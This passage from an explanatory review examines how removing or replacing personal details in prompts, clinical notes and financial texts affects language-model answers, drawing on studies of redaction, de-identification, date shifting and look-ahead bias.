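| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 97.1 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 98.0 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 79.6 | 91.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 79.5 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
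| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 75.3 | 96.4 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 97.2 | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4 | 75.0 | 22.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3 | 32.1 | 69.7 | 56.2 |

GPT-5 could answer with placeholders for 85.7% of the details in open-ended prompts, but Zhou and colleagues observe that replacing every detected detail "often breaks utility". The ShareGPT messages had nearly seven details each, and GPT-5 needed 17% of them, or slightly more than one per message, in original or generalized form.

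Names rarely matter to the answer. In ShareGPT prompts, 94% of names and 96% of organizations could be removed without hurting GPT-5's answers, compared with only 78% of dates and times and 69% of places. The lower figure for places makes sense for requests such as travel plans, where the answer depends on the place.

Some technical requests can't be answered usefully without a specific identifier, such as a company's own error code. Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, tested a system that generalizes sensitive details, for example by turning "Project Titan" into "a strategic internal initiative". They found that for these requests, no version of the prompt offers both strong privacy and a good answer. They prefer generalization to deletion because deletion fragments the text and makes models perform worse. The results for GPT-5 suggest that numbered placeholders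 seldom have this effect on a large model.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models tolerate more removal. The smallest model tolerated far less than the rest, but the trend among the other eight is weak. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, tolerated the removal of more details from open-ended prompts than Claude Sonnet 4 did. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more removal than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

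The method may also explain part of the smallest model's result. A model with half a billion parameters can easily give a poor answer even with all the information. If it happens to answer poorly in both tests of a detail, the search records that detail as necessary.

The results for open-ended answers can also overstate how much text can be removed, because GPT-4o judged each answer only once and the search stopped at the first pass. If each version lacking necessary information had a 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such versions would pass is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The true chance of a lucky pass is unknown, but the open-ended percentages are probably somewhat too high.

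GPT-4.1 still chose the right answers when placeholders replaced 97% of the 743 health details in the MedQA medical questions. This is the strangest result, because a diagnosis depends mostly on health details. The model must have found the answers some other way. The detector may have left enough of each case in place, the answer options may have contained hints, or the model may have seen the questions in training, a risk that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. None of these would help a doctor who asks about a new patient.

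### More capable, but losing more points

These results need not contradict Deußer and colleagues' finding that stronger models lose more points under anonymization. Zhou and colleagues measured how much could be removed from a prompt while keeping the score fixed, whereas Deußer and colleagues measured how the score changed after a fixed removal.

All five models that Deußer and colleagues tested lost a similar share of their scores, so the stronger ones lost more points mainly because they started higher. Zhou and colleagues started every model at 100% on the multiple-choice questions by selecting only those that all nine models had answered correctly five times. This selection favored easy questions, since even Qwen2.5-0.5B had to get them right, and it did not exclude lucky guesses. The five runs used temperature 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a model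 that guessed right once would usually do so in all five.

The other difference is that the search chose what to remove separately for each prompt and model, after seeing the answers. The tool that Deußer and colleagues used replaced both exchange rates in the euro question, even though the question asked which was higher. The search would have restored or generalized at least one of them as soon as the answer failed. A strong model can therefore need fewer details than a weak one when someone chooses them carefully, but still lose more points when a tool removes details indiscriminately. Most real systems remove details indiscriminately, so a user of GPT-5 shouldn't expect a detector to hide 86% of them without making the answers worse.

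### What the quality check could miss

GPT-4o was instructed to pass an answer that covers "all key points or needs expressed in the user message", but a good answer sometimes also covers needs the user did not express. Suppose someone mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks for a week of salad recipes. Given the original prompt, a model might warn that suddenly eating more leafy greens can weaken the drug, but if the drug is hidden, it might give the same recipes without the warning. Because the user asked only for recipes, the answer without the warning could still pass, and the search would count the warfarin as unnecessary.

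Zhou and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against people in two ways. On 150 pairs of answers, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict about 94% of the time when all five annotators agreed, and about 69% of the time when at least three did. In a separate study with 90 participants, 33% of the judgments favored the answer to the original prompt, 31% favored the answer to the altered one, and 37% found no difference. When the researchers lowered the required score from 10 out of 10 to 8, 44% favored the answer to the original prompt and 28% favored the answer to the altered one.

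This is good evidence that the strict check preserves the quality that ordinary readers notice. But a reader who doesn't know that warfarin interacts with leafy greens won't notice that the warning is missing. On the multiple-choice questions, only the chosen option counted, so the check could not detect a lost warning.

### Filling in the blanks

A placeholder offers little privacy if the rest of the prompt reveals what it replaced. In a slide presentation of the method, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a request for a trip to San Francisco and Yosemite National Park. The version that passes replaces "California" with a placeholder but keeps "Yosemite National Park", so a reader can still work out the state. Such details count as hidden in the percentages above.

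To find out how common this is, Zhou and colleagues gave the altered prompts to two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini Flash 1.5, and asked them to guess each original value. Depending on the dataset, the models guessed 2.7% to 7.7% of placeholders and 5.6% to 14.9% of generalizations correctly. In a second test, the models were told only what kinds of detail to look for. On WildChat, their first guess at a name was right 90.3% of the time with the original text and never with the altered text. For occupations, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 8.0%. Zhou and colleagues later had GPT-5 try to recover the original details from prompts that its own search had produced, and its success rates were also low.

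The Yosemite case therefore seems to be an exception. But the attackers had to rely on the text alone and recover the original wording. An attacker who guessed "about 45" for a 43-year-old patient would presumably have scored nothing, even though an approximate age can help identify someone. The test also did not measure whether an attacker with outside information could name the person.

### Asking the model what it needs

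A practical tool has to decide what to hide before the main model sees the prompt. The obvious way is to ask a model which details the task requires. Zhou and colleagues gave eight of the nine models each prompt with its details marked, and asked them to choose, for each detail, the most private action that would preserve the quality of the answer. The ninth, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could not follow the required format. The table compares some of these predictions with the search results for the same model on ShareGPT, in percent.

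| Model | Search: placeholder | Generalized | Kept | Prediction: placeholder | Generalized | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.9 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 55.7 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 96.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.0 | 11.9 | 13.0 | 51.7 | 47.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.3 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 54.2 | 44.6 |

GPT-5 would have kept 30.5% of the details, more than four times as many as it needed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may lack awareness of what information they need to solve a task. But keeping some extra details is reasonable when a predictor can't test its choices. If each placeholder had an independent one-in-ten chance of spoiling the answer, replacing seven details would leave a 48% chance of a good answer.

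But caution doesn't explain everything. GPT-4.1 chose to generalize all 20 web addresses and all four e-mail addresses in the ShareGPT prompts. A generalized e-mail address is no more useful than a placeholder, so this looks like a tendency to choose the middle option.

The wording of the request may contribute to the habit. The instructions told models to prefer stronger protection only if quality stayed the same. When Zhou and colleagues removed that condition, GPT-5's use of placeholders rose only from 13.8% to 18.9% on ShareGPT. On MedQA it rose from 54.6% to 82.8%, more than half of the way to the 96.4% that the search found. They concluded that the condition hardly mattered, which fits the ShareGPT result but not the MedQA one.

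Some predictions hid more than GPT-5's search result and still passed the quality check. So the search doesn't always find the most private acceptable version, and the gap between prediction and optimum may be larger than the gap in the table.

### Redacting before anyone has asked a question

When a user sends a request, the prompt only has to keep the details that affect that one answer. An organization that removes sensitive information from its files for later use doesn't know what people will ask, so it has to keep as much harmless information as possible. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured how well models do this.

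The benchmark contains 514 texts, mostly e-mails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. It also has 187 written policies, which range from keeping instructors' names confidential to protecting all strategic business information. Jeon and colleagues listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the texts and marked which ones violated a policy. After a model redacted a text, GPT-4.1-mini judged which statements a reader could still infer from it.

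The models either masked sensitive words or rewrote the text in more general terms, in one or two rounds.

| Method | Sensitive statements removed (%) | Harmless statements preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, masking | 41.8 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one round of rewriting | 59.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5, two rounds | 77.1 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, two rounds | 80.9 | 37.6 |
| Researchers by hand, lightest version | 62.8 | 85.2 |
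| Researchers by hand, strictest version | 72.6 | 57.5 |

Of the eleven models tested, GPT-5-mini removed the largest amount of sensitive information, but it also destroyed 62% of the harmless information. One e-mail recommends an Enron employee for an award because she worked seven days a week for about two months and often arrived before 4 a.m. After GPT-4.1-mini rewrote it once, the e-mail praises an unnamed employee's "exceptional dedication". A model could still summarize the rewritten e-mail, but it would have little evidence for judging whether she deserved the award.

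This loss is much larger than in the search by Zhou and colleagues, partly because that search counts only losses that affect the answer. The policies in *RedacBench* also cover whole subjects, which a program can't remove by replacing a few names. A better balance is possible, since the lightest of the researchers' own versions removed slightly more sensitive information than Claude Sonnet 4 did and preserved far more of the rest.

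The percentages depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-4.1-mini judged texts that GPT-4.1 had masked, it counted 36.4% of the sensitive statements as gone and 82.0% of the harmless ones as remaining. When GPT-5 judged the same texts, the figures were 86.6% and 36.8%, because it was much stricter about whether a statement followed from the text. All five judges that Jeon and colleagues tried ranked masking and the two rewriting methods in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

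Redaction is harder still when a text arrives in pieces, as in a chat. GPT-4.1-nano removed 64.1% of the sensitive statements when it saw whole texts, but 55.2% when it redacted them a few sentences at a time, because some details are sensitive only in light of what comes later. *RedactionBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of 200 documents, also treats privacy as dependent on context, including who holds the information and why. It compares 35 models and concludes that this kind of redaction remains unsolved.

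## Medical records: what de-identification costs clinical tasks

De-identified notes reach a model in three situations. Researchers may train a model on de-identified notes that a hospital has shared, and the hospital then runs it on ordinary notes. A hospital may train a model on its own original notes and later have to feed it de-identified ones. Or a doctor may paste a de-identified note into the prompt of a general model that wasn't trained for the task.

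Results may not hold across models that are trained differently or used for different tasks. Training on de-identified notes lets a model get used to placeholders, but it may also learn false patterns from invented values. A model trained on the original notes has had no practice with placeholders. People often ask a general model broad questions, such as what to do next for a patient, so it may need details that a program built only to find drug names can ignore.

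### Models trained for one clinical task

Lange, Adel and Strötgen (2020), in *Closing the Gap*, trained a small model to mark medical concepts in Spanish case reports. They trained and tested it both on the original reports and on versions in which typed placeholders replaced the identifiers a detector had found. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, out of 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
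|---|---|---|
| Originals | Originals | 89.7 |
| Originals | Placeholders | 89.6 |
| Placeholders | Originals | 89.6 |
| Placeholders | Placeholders | 90.0 |

Lange and colleagues conclude that placeholders slightly help when they appear in both training and use, and that a mismatch between the two lowers scores. The gain is plausible, because a model given placeholders doesn't have to learn that thousands of different surnames are not drugs. But the mismatch lowered scores by only 0.1 points, and even the gain of 0.3 is small when each score comes from the best of three training runs. It is safer to conclude that finding medical concepts hardly depends on names and addresses.

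They also built a model in two connected parts. The first marks identifiers, and the second extracts the concepts from text in which each identifier is replaced by its type. The model scored 90.0 in Spanish and 88.7 in English. A version in which both parts received the full text scored 90.3 and 88.9, so hiding the identifiers from the second part lowered the scores by at most 0.3 points.

Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues trained models on redacted notes, tested them on original ones, and found similarly small effects across five kinds of clinical task. Harsher alterations lowered performance more. Masking every number made little difference on most datasets but lowered performance by 5.1% on one about medications, where doses and strengths are numbers. Another method merged the records of several patients into one document. On a task about conditions related to obesity, this lowered performance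 by 12.5% with two records per document and 37% with four. Merging was the only method that gave any protection against someone who held the original records and searched them for the closest match.

Redaction may have looked harmless in that study partly because there was little to redact. Two of the six datasets consist of sentences from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records in which placeholders had already replaced names and dates. The only statistically significant gain from redaction came from one of these two datasets, so removing names is unlikely to explain it.

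### Pretraining on placeholders or on invented values

Other researchers have altered the text used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns language by predicting missing words in a large body of text. Vakili and colleagues (2022) pretrained BERT, a small language model, on automatically pseudonymized Swedish clinical notes. They found no drop in performance on six later tasks, according to *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (Bao, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues report that deleting every sentence that contained an identifier did no harm either.

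Bao and colleagues point out that such a result could mean either that the surrogates preserved what the model needed or that the tasks never depended on the few words that identify people. The scores would be the same either way, but a hospital with a different task could rely on the result only if the first explanation is correct.

Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, compared placeholders with realistic replacements in pretraining. They used the two million notes in MIMIC-III, where placeholders make up about 6% of the text. In a second copy, they replaced each placeholder with an invented value of the same kind. They then continued pretraining four models on each copy.

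The models pretrained on placeholders learned to write them. When one of them had to fill the blank after "Delivering OB: Dr.", it produced an asterisk, which is part of the MIMIC-III placeholders. The version pretrained on invented values produced "Jones". But this difference hardly affected performance after Landes and colleagues trained all the models further to detect identifiers. Two multilingual models scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher after pretraining on invented values than on placeholders, and two English ones scored about 0.2 points lower. One English model pretrained on invented values mistook TSH, a thyroid-stimulating hormone, for a place, but it correctly treated "Gleason" as the name of a prostate cancer score, which the version pretrained on placeholders did not.

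The experiment tested identifier detection, which isn't a clinical task, so it can't show whether a model learns false medical information from invented values, though it might. Landes and colleagues drew dates at random from 2010 to 2022 and ages from 1 to 110, without regard to the rest of the note. Notes used for pretraining can therefore describe an eight-year-old with dementia, or give a discharge date two years before admission.

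### The same words replaced in two ways

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, separated the effect of replacing identifiers from the effect of the detector. The medical part of the study, led from Erlangen in Germany, used 400 German cardiology letters. Their real identifiers had already been removed, so the researchers inserted invented ones. They then made two altered versions, one with surrogates and one with typed placeholders, replacing exactly the same words in both. They tested models on the original and both altered versions without retraining them. They left dates unchanged, so the results don't include the effect of altering them.

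The researchers combined 15 detectors under two rules. The permissive rule replaced anything that at least one detector marked, and the precise rule required eight of the 15 to agree. Even a permissive combination of only 13 detectors altered 13% of the words that were not identifiers.

Surrogates had little effect on extracting medications from the letters. The score was 0.371 on the originals. It fell by 0.008 under the precise rule, which chance could explain, and by 0.020 under the permissive rule, a small but statistically significant loss. A drug name doesn't identify anyone, so a precise detector doesn't flag it, but with 15 detectors at least one may well mistake an unusual drug name for a surname. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because the model was already missing or misreading many medications in the originals.

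De-identification reduced performance more on the task of identifying which section of a letter a passage belongs to. The score was 0.749 on the originals and fell by 0.072 with surrogates and by 0.038 with placeholders. Because both versions replace the same words, the surrogates' false values must account for the difference. A likely reason is over-redaction. When a detector wrongly marks a clinical word, a placeholder leaves a visible gap, while a surrogate inserts the name of a person or a clinic.

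A third measure seems to show the opposite, but only because of how it is scored. Agreement on names was 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders. The score compares the names that a recognition program finds in the original text with those it finds in the altered text. Suppose a letter contains the sentence "Dr. Weber referred Mrs. Klein." The program marks Weber and Klein. If the surrogates are Braun and Vogel, it marks two names in the same places, and agreement is complete. If the sentence becomes "Dr. [PERSON] referred Mrs. [PERSON]," it marks nothing, because it never treats "[PERSON]" as a name, and agreement is zero. But the placeholders show exactly where the two people are mentioned, and a one-line rule would let the program find both.

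Maier and colleagues give the same explanation for the low score. They still conclude that surrogates are better for tasks about individual words and placeholders for tasks about whole documents. The section results support the advice on documents. The advice on individual words rests mainly on the name scores, because the paper gives no medication scores for placeholders. The detector rule mattered at least as much as the form of replacement. On a set of court judgments, switching from the permissive to the precise rule raised agreement on names from 0.478 to 0.898. Privacy also matters when choosing between the two forms, because they differed in how easily a model could guess the hidden names.

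Surrogates also cause problems when a model has to follow patients through many documents. The Erlangen program treats "Dr. Weber" and "Weber" as the same person but "Kay Weber" as someone else, which can split one medical history into two. Names received different surrogates in different documents at a rate of 5.0% in the letters and 37.7% in a collection of real e-mails, where people's names appear in more forms.

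Other systems can make two people appear to be one. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes a Stanford program that computes each surrogate from a secret key and the original value. In a test with invented values, more than a third of three- to five-digit identification numbers received the same surrogate as another number, but none of the eight-digit numbers did.

### Diagnoses from a prompted model

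The best evidence on general models that receive the notes in a prompt comes from Bao and colleagues. They gave 250 Spanish case reports to three small open-weight models, two versions of Qwen 3.5 and one of Gemma 4. The models had to decide whether each patient had a diagnosis in each of eight chapters of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. They tested replacing identifying details with surrogates from a commercial tool, surrogates from Faker (a program that generates random false data) and asterisks.

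None of the replacements measurably changed accuracy. The differences ranged from −0.4 to +0.5 points, and every 95% confidence interval lay within one point of zero. The researchers work for the company that makes the commercial tool, but the results don't favor the tool, since asterisks did just as well.

But the test was easy for de-identification, because identifying a circulatory disease depends on symptoms and findings, which a good detector leaves in place. The names and addresses in these reports were invented, so they couldn't carry real information about the illness. The commercial tool also replaced only 52% of the marked identifiers, and the other two versions changed only those same values. Deußer and colleagues found a larger loss on medical exam questions, perhaps because their tool also replaced some medical content.

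### When the detector removes clinical facts

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) measured how often detectors wrongly remove clinical information. They tested several detectors on 204 Canadian letters referring patients to rheumatologists and on 2,000 MIMIC-III discharge summaries whose placeholders they had filled with invented values. For three detectors on each set, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 randomly chosen words that the detector had wrongly removed. They marked the removals that changed clinical information, and physicians judged which of these could affect diagnosis or treatment.

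The last column of the table is an estimate. It is the number of wrongly removed words times the share that was clinically relevant, divided by the number of documents.

| Text | Detector | Words wrongly removed | Clinically relevant | Could affect diagnosis or treatment | Relevant words lost per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 4% | 3% | 4.0 |
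| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 3% | 2% | 4.1 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 18% | 13% | 2.1 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 89% | 77% | 13.9 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 53% | 44% | 4.3 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 50% | 39% | 12.6 |

The removed words included drug names, doses and the "stop" in "stop smoking". Without "stop", a reader can't tell whether the doctor advised the patient to quit or noted that the patient smokes.

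The percentages are much lower for the letters, largely because of what counted as a wrong removal. The researchers wanted to hide only the patients' identities, so removing a doctor's name or a clinic's telephone number was an error. Such removals made up between 36% and 66% of the sampled errors in the letters, but at most 33% in the discharge summaries, so a smaller share of the letters' errors mattered clinically.

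Llama probably removed about half as many clinical words per letter as the other two. A larger share of its errors on the letters were clinically relevant (18%), but it made far fewer errors. This comparison is rough, since the lowest percentage is based on only 14 cases.

Posada and colleagues cite a physician review as showing that most wrong removals changed the clinical meaning of a note. This is the review by Aghakasiri and colleagues, so the citation isn't independent confirmation. The claim also holds only for the discharge summaries, where Llama's share was barely over half.

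An automatic measure could let hospitals find such losses without paying physicians to look for them. One existing measure predicts diagnosis codes from a note before and after de-identification and checks whether they match. Aghakasiri and colleagues compared it with manual review on ten letters and ten summaries. Its correlation with the reviewers' judgments was −0.34 on the letters and 0.04 on the summaries, so it was useless as a substitute for manual review. Their own measure, which uses Llama to judge whether short passages have lost clinical meaning, had correlations of 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on the summaries.

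Accuracy in assigning diagnosis codes doesn't show whether de-identification has removed details needed for treatment, because a missing dose or a missing "stop" usually leaves the diagnosis unchanged. The reassuring result with the Spanish case reports has the same limitation, since a model can assign every patient to the right ICD-10 chapter from notes that are no longer safe for choosing a dose.

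How much a detector removes also depends on where the notes come from. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Dutch notes without adapting it. In hospital notes it removed 0.61% of the non-identifying text, not much more than the 0.17% and 0.36% that two physicians marked by hand. In notes from a general practice it removed 11.46% of the non-identifying text and still missed a third of the identifying text. A detector that Hellemans and colleagues had trained on hospital notes removed only 0.29% of the non-identifying text in notes from the same practice. So a hospital or practice should check a detector on its own notes before trusting a published figure.

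### Ages and dates as clinical facts

Correctly removing a name usually doesn't harm performance on a clinical task. Replacing an age or a date can harm it even when done correctly, because these details help describe the illness as well as identify the patient.

Bao and colleagues also asked their three models for each patient's age group. Accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points when asterisks replaced the identifiers, and by 14 to 23 points with the random surrogates from Faker. The commercial tool, which kept ages closer to the originals, changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points in either direction. If an age is missing, a model can often estimate it from a mention of school, retirement or prostate disease, but a random age overrides these clues. The same random ages had no effect on the diagnosis scores, which is another sign that the diagnosis test could detect little.

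Rounding can also strip the useful detail from an age. Hellemans and colleagues give the example of a two-month-old baby who becomes "0 years old", a result they say to avoid. Their program, MedDeID, keeps more detail for younger patients. It gives whole years from the age of 12, years and months from the age of 2, and months from six months. Below that it uses months and weeks, then weeks and days, and only days for the first 28 days of life. A baby of 61 days would be 8 weeks and 5 days old.

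An invented note shows what can depend on this:

> Born 2 March 2026. Seen 23 March 2026 with a temperature of 38.4 °C. Feeding well, no other symptoms.

The baby is 21 days old. At that age, fever alone is normally reason to admit the child, test blood, urine and spinal fluid, and start antibiotics, because a dangerous bacterial infection may cause no other symptom. A child several months old with the same temperature who looks well can often go home after an examination and perhaps a urine test.

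| Alteration | What the model reads | Apparent age | Reasonable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Born 2 March, seen 23 March | 21 days | Admit, test and treat |
| Both dates move by 40 days | Born 11 April, seen 2 May | 21 days | Admit, test and treat |
| The dates move by 40 and 130 days | Born 11 April, seen 31 July | 111 days | Examine, probably send home |
| Age in whole years | 0 years old | Anything under a year | Ask for the exact age |
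| Typed placeholders | Born [DATE], seen [DATE] | Unknown | Ask for the age |

Shifting the birth and visit dates separately is the most dangerous alteration because the note still looks complete and ordinary, so nothing in it would prompt a question from the model or the doctor. The Safe Harbor rules cause the same problem as reducing dates to whole years, since they leave only "2026" for both the birth and the visit.

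The remedy is to move all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. Posada and colleagues describe a program that shifts dates by 3 to 180 days in either direction, using a secret key and the patient's identity to derive the number. In a test with 2,000 invented cases, the program preserved every interval between dates. Posada and colleagues did not test whether a model draws the same clinical conclusions from the shifted notes.

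Vague dates need more care. If a note mentions only "May 2023" and the shift is ten days, a program could treat the date as 1 May and write "May" again, or as 31 May and write "June". Hellemans and colleagues instead shift the whole month, so 1 to 31 May becomes 11 May to 10 June. The program then writes "May/June 2023", which is no more precise than the original.

Shifting every date in a record by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them but can change the season or year in which events appear to happen. A shift of 180 days moves a January cough into July, when a doctor would be less likely to suspect influenza. If the shift is backward, it also moves a COVID-19 vaccination from January 2021 to July 2020, before the vaccines were in general use. Hellemans and colleagues recommend shifts of more than a year where possible, and they tested their program with a shift of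 371 days. Because that is 53 weeks, each date keeps its day of the week and moves by only about six days within the year. They note that keeping the weekday helps people who use the notes but doesn't protect patients.

Shifting each patient's dates by a different amount also changes the intervals between events in different patients' records. If a kidney donor and the recipient have their operations on the same day, the operations can appear months apart in the shifted records. A model that reads both records could conclude that the kidney came from someone else.

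If a program shifts the dates in a record but misses one, the error can also change the answer, which a missed name rarely does. In the transplant example, the operation was on 3 March and the donor's fever began on 9 March. If the program moves the operation by 49 days to 21 April but leaves the date of the fever unchanged, the fever seems to have started 43 days before the operation, and a doctor would no longer suspect an infected wound.

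Hellemans and colleagues found that their full system failed to correctly convert 3.4% of the dates and ages in hospital notes and 6.0% of those in general practice notes. For ages and birth dates alone, the failure rates were 8.4% and 16.3%. Some of these failures occurred even when the program had the date's exact location, mostly because it couldn't parse an unusual format, such as a year shortened with an apostrophe.

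## When a name brings in knowledge from training

A model may have learned a lot about a person or company in training, so removing the name can keep it from using facts that aren't in the text. The best evidence comes from finance, where researchers can check predictions against later share prices and credit ratings.

What the model knows about a named firm can be relevant. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs are another sign of trouble if the firm is a retailer close to bankruptcy, but may be a sign of disciplined cost control if it is a highly profitable technology company. Indexed placeholders turn both announcements into "FIRM-1 will lay off NUMBER-1 employees".

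The model may also have learned the outcome itself in training. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its stock symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to a rise. Kodak's shares had risen by about 318% during the day after news of a government loan, and the press covered the story for months.

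Such memories can make a backtest, which tests a forecasting method on past data, unreliable. A trader who tests a model on headlines from 2020 wants to know how well it will work on tomorrow's headlines, when it can't have read about the prices that follow. Look-ahead bias occurs when a forecast uses knowledge of what happened after the date of the text. Distraction occurs when a model's general knowledge of a company outweighs the news in the text.

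Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of a headline that Google will announce its results for the third quarter of 2019 tomorrow. This is neither good nor bad news. A model might label it bad because it learned in training that the results were poor, which is look-ahead bias. If it learned only that Google did well in 2019, it might label the headline good, which is distraction.

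### Headlines about "Blahblahblah"

Glasserman and Lin tested GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, on headlines from January 2015 to December 2022. The model judged whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain for the company's short-term share price. A simulated strategy then bought shares with good news, bet against those with bad news, and held each position for about a day.

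The researchers ran the strategy again after replacing each company's name with "Blahblahblah". Their program also looked for abbreviations such as "GE" and for up to 20 products per company, so it removed "Xbox" as well as "Microsoft". They had tried spaCy first, but it often missed companies and removed important content. Their own program also missed some references, such as the game "Halo Infinite" in a headline about Microsoft, which would reveal the company to many readers.

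The table gives average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent), ignoring trading costs.

| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, 6,723 companies | Training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | Afterwards | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, 678 large companies | Training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
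| Thomson Reuters | Afterwards | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Knowing how a price moved next should only raise a strategy's return. So look-ahead bias can't explain why, during the training period, the strategy earned 5.89 and 3.10 basis points a day more without names. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 4.37, but that is the difference between the standard deviations.) Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction lowered returns more than look-ahead bias raised them.

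Look-ahead bias can't affect predictions from headlines published after the training period, but distraction still can. Hiding names in these headlines still seemed to help with the large companies, which presumably appeared most in GPT-3.5's training data, although the evidence is borderline. It seemed to hurt with the other headlines, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of what Glasserman and Lin call distraction may also come from training data about later events. One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified this as bad news for Allergan when the name was included and good news when it was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15%. The model's answer may have reflected training data about the collapse. Glasserman and Lin count only knowledge of the immediate price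 response as look-ahead bias, so this case falls under distraction. By the broader definition, it is look-ahead bias, even though trading on it would have lost money. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that training data about later events influenced GPT-3.5. It shows only that the model's knowledge of companies was, on balance, a poor guide to the next day's price.

They attribute part of the loss to overconfidence. When GPT-3.5 was wrong about a Thomson Reuters headline with the name and neutral without it, the strategy with names lost 138 basis points on average. In the reverse case, the strategy without names lost only 91. But the same table shows that including the name turned a neutral answer into a wrong one for 4.99% of headlines and into a right one for 5.17%, and the right ones gained 141 basis points on average. These gains and losses roughly offset each other, so the large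 losses alone don't explain the lower return.

### Recalling an outcome and using it

Gao and colleagues found clearer signs of look-ahead bias in a newer model, Llama. They asked it the Kodak question for 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, giving only the company and the date each time. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and they measured recall as the combined probability of "up" and "down". Recall was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases. For 2024, after the training data ended, recall never reached 0.0001.

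They then had Llama predict returns from the headlines. Its predictions were better where recall was stronger, with one standard deviation more recall strengthening the link between prediction and return by about 32%. In 2024 Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but that check adds little because recall was close to zero for every company, which left almost nothing to compare. Heavily covered events might also be easier to predict from a headline, even without memory.

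A model can recognize a period or a company without using what it remembers about it. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, a 2026 paper on forecasting US consumer confidence, the model gpt-6-luna received economic data and headlines without dates. When asked, it named the exact month 81% of the time. But its memory of the confidence index contained errors that would have appeared in its forecasts if it had used that memory, and they didn't appear.

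Changing a date is another way to look for hidden knowledge. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models the same economic statistics with a real or a false date. Every model forecast lower values with the real date, 15 November 2008, than with the false one, despite an instruction to ignore later events. This alone doesn't prove look-ahead bias, since any forecaster in November 2008 knew that a financial crisis was under way. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, separates knowledge tied to the company from knowledge tied to the date by hiding the company, the date, both or neither.

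### Credit downgrades with and without names

Wu and colleagues asked whether hiding names removes useful information as well as bias. They had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss their results with investors, and estimate the chance that the rating agency S&P would lower the company's credit rating within 12 months. The main sample has 2,488 transcripts from November 2023 to December 2024. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it can't have included the outcomes.

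They de-identified the transcripts in two ways. In the first, spaCy replaced names, places, dates, amounts and other details, about 19% of the text, with indexed placeholders. In the second, GPT-4o-mini masked the details and tried to guess the company and the date. If it succeeded, it rewrote the text and tried again, for up to three rounds.

The table shows how many percentage points more likely a downgrade was when the model's score was one standard deviation higher. The figures control for the company's size, debt, profits and other financial measures.

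| Text the model read | Increase in downgrade probability |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| All details replaced by spaCy | 4.7 |
| Masked and rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 4.9 |
| spaCy, but numbers and dates kept | 5.8 |
| spaCy, but names of companies, people and groups kept | 5.8 |
| spaCy, but products, events, laws and similar details kept | 5.1 |
| spaCy, but places kept | 4.9 |

When Wu and colleagues used the original score and a de-identified score together, the de-identified one added nothing detectable. The loss was larger with the reasoning model o3-mini, where the figure fell from 7.0 to 4.6.

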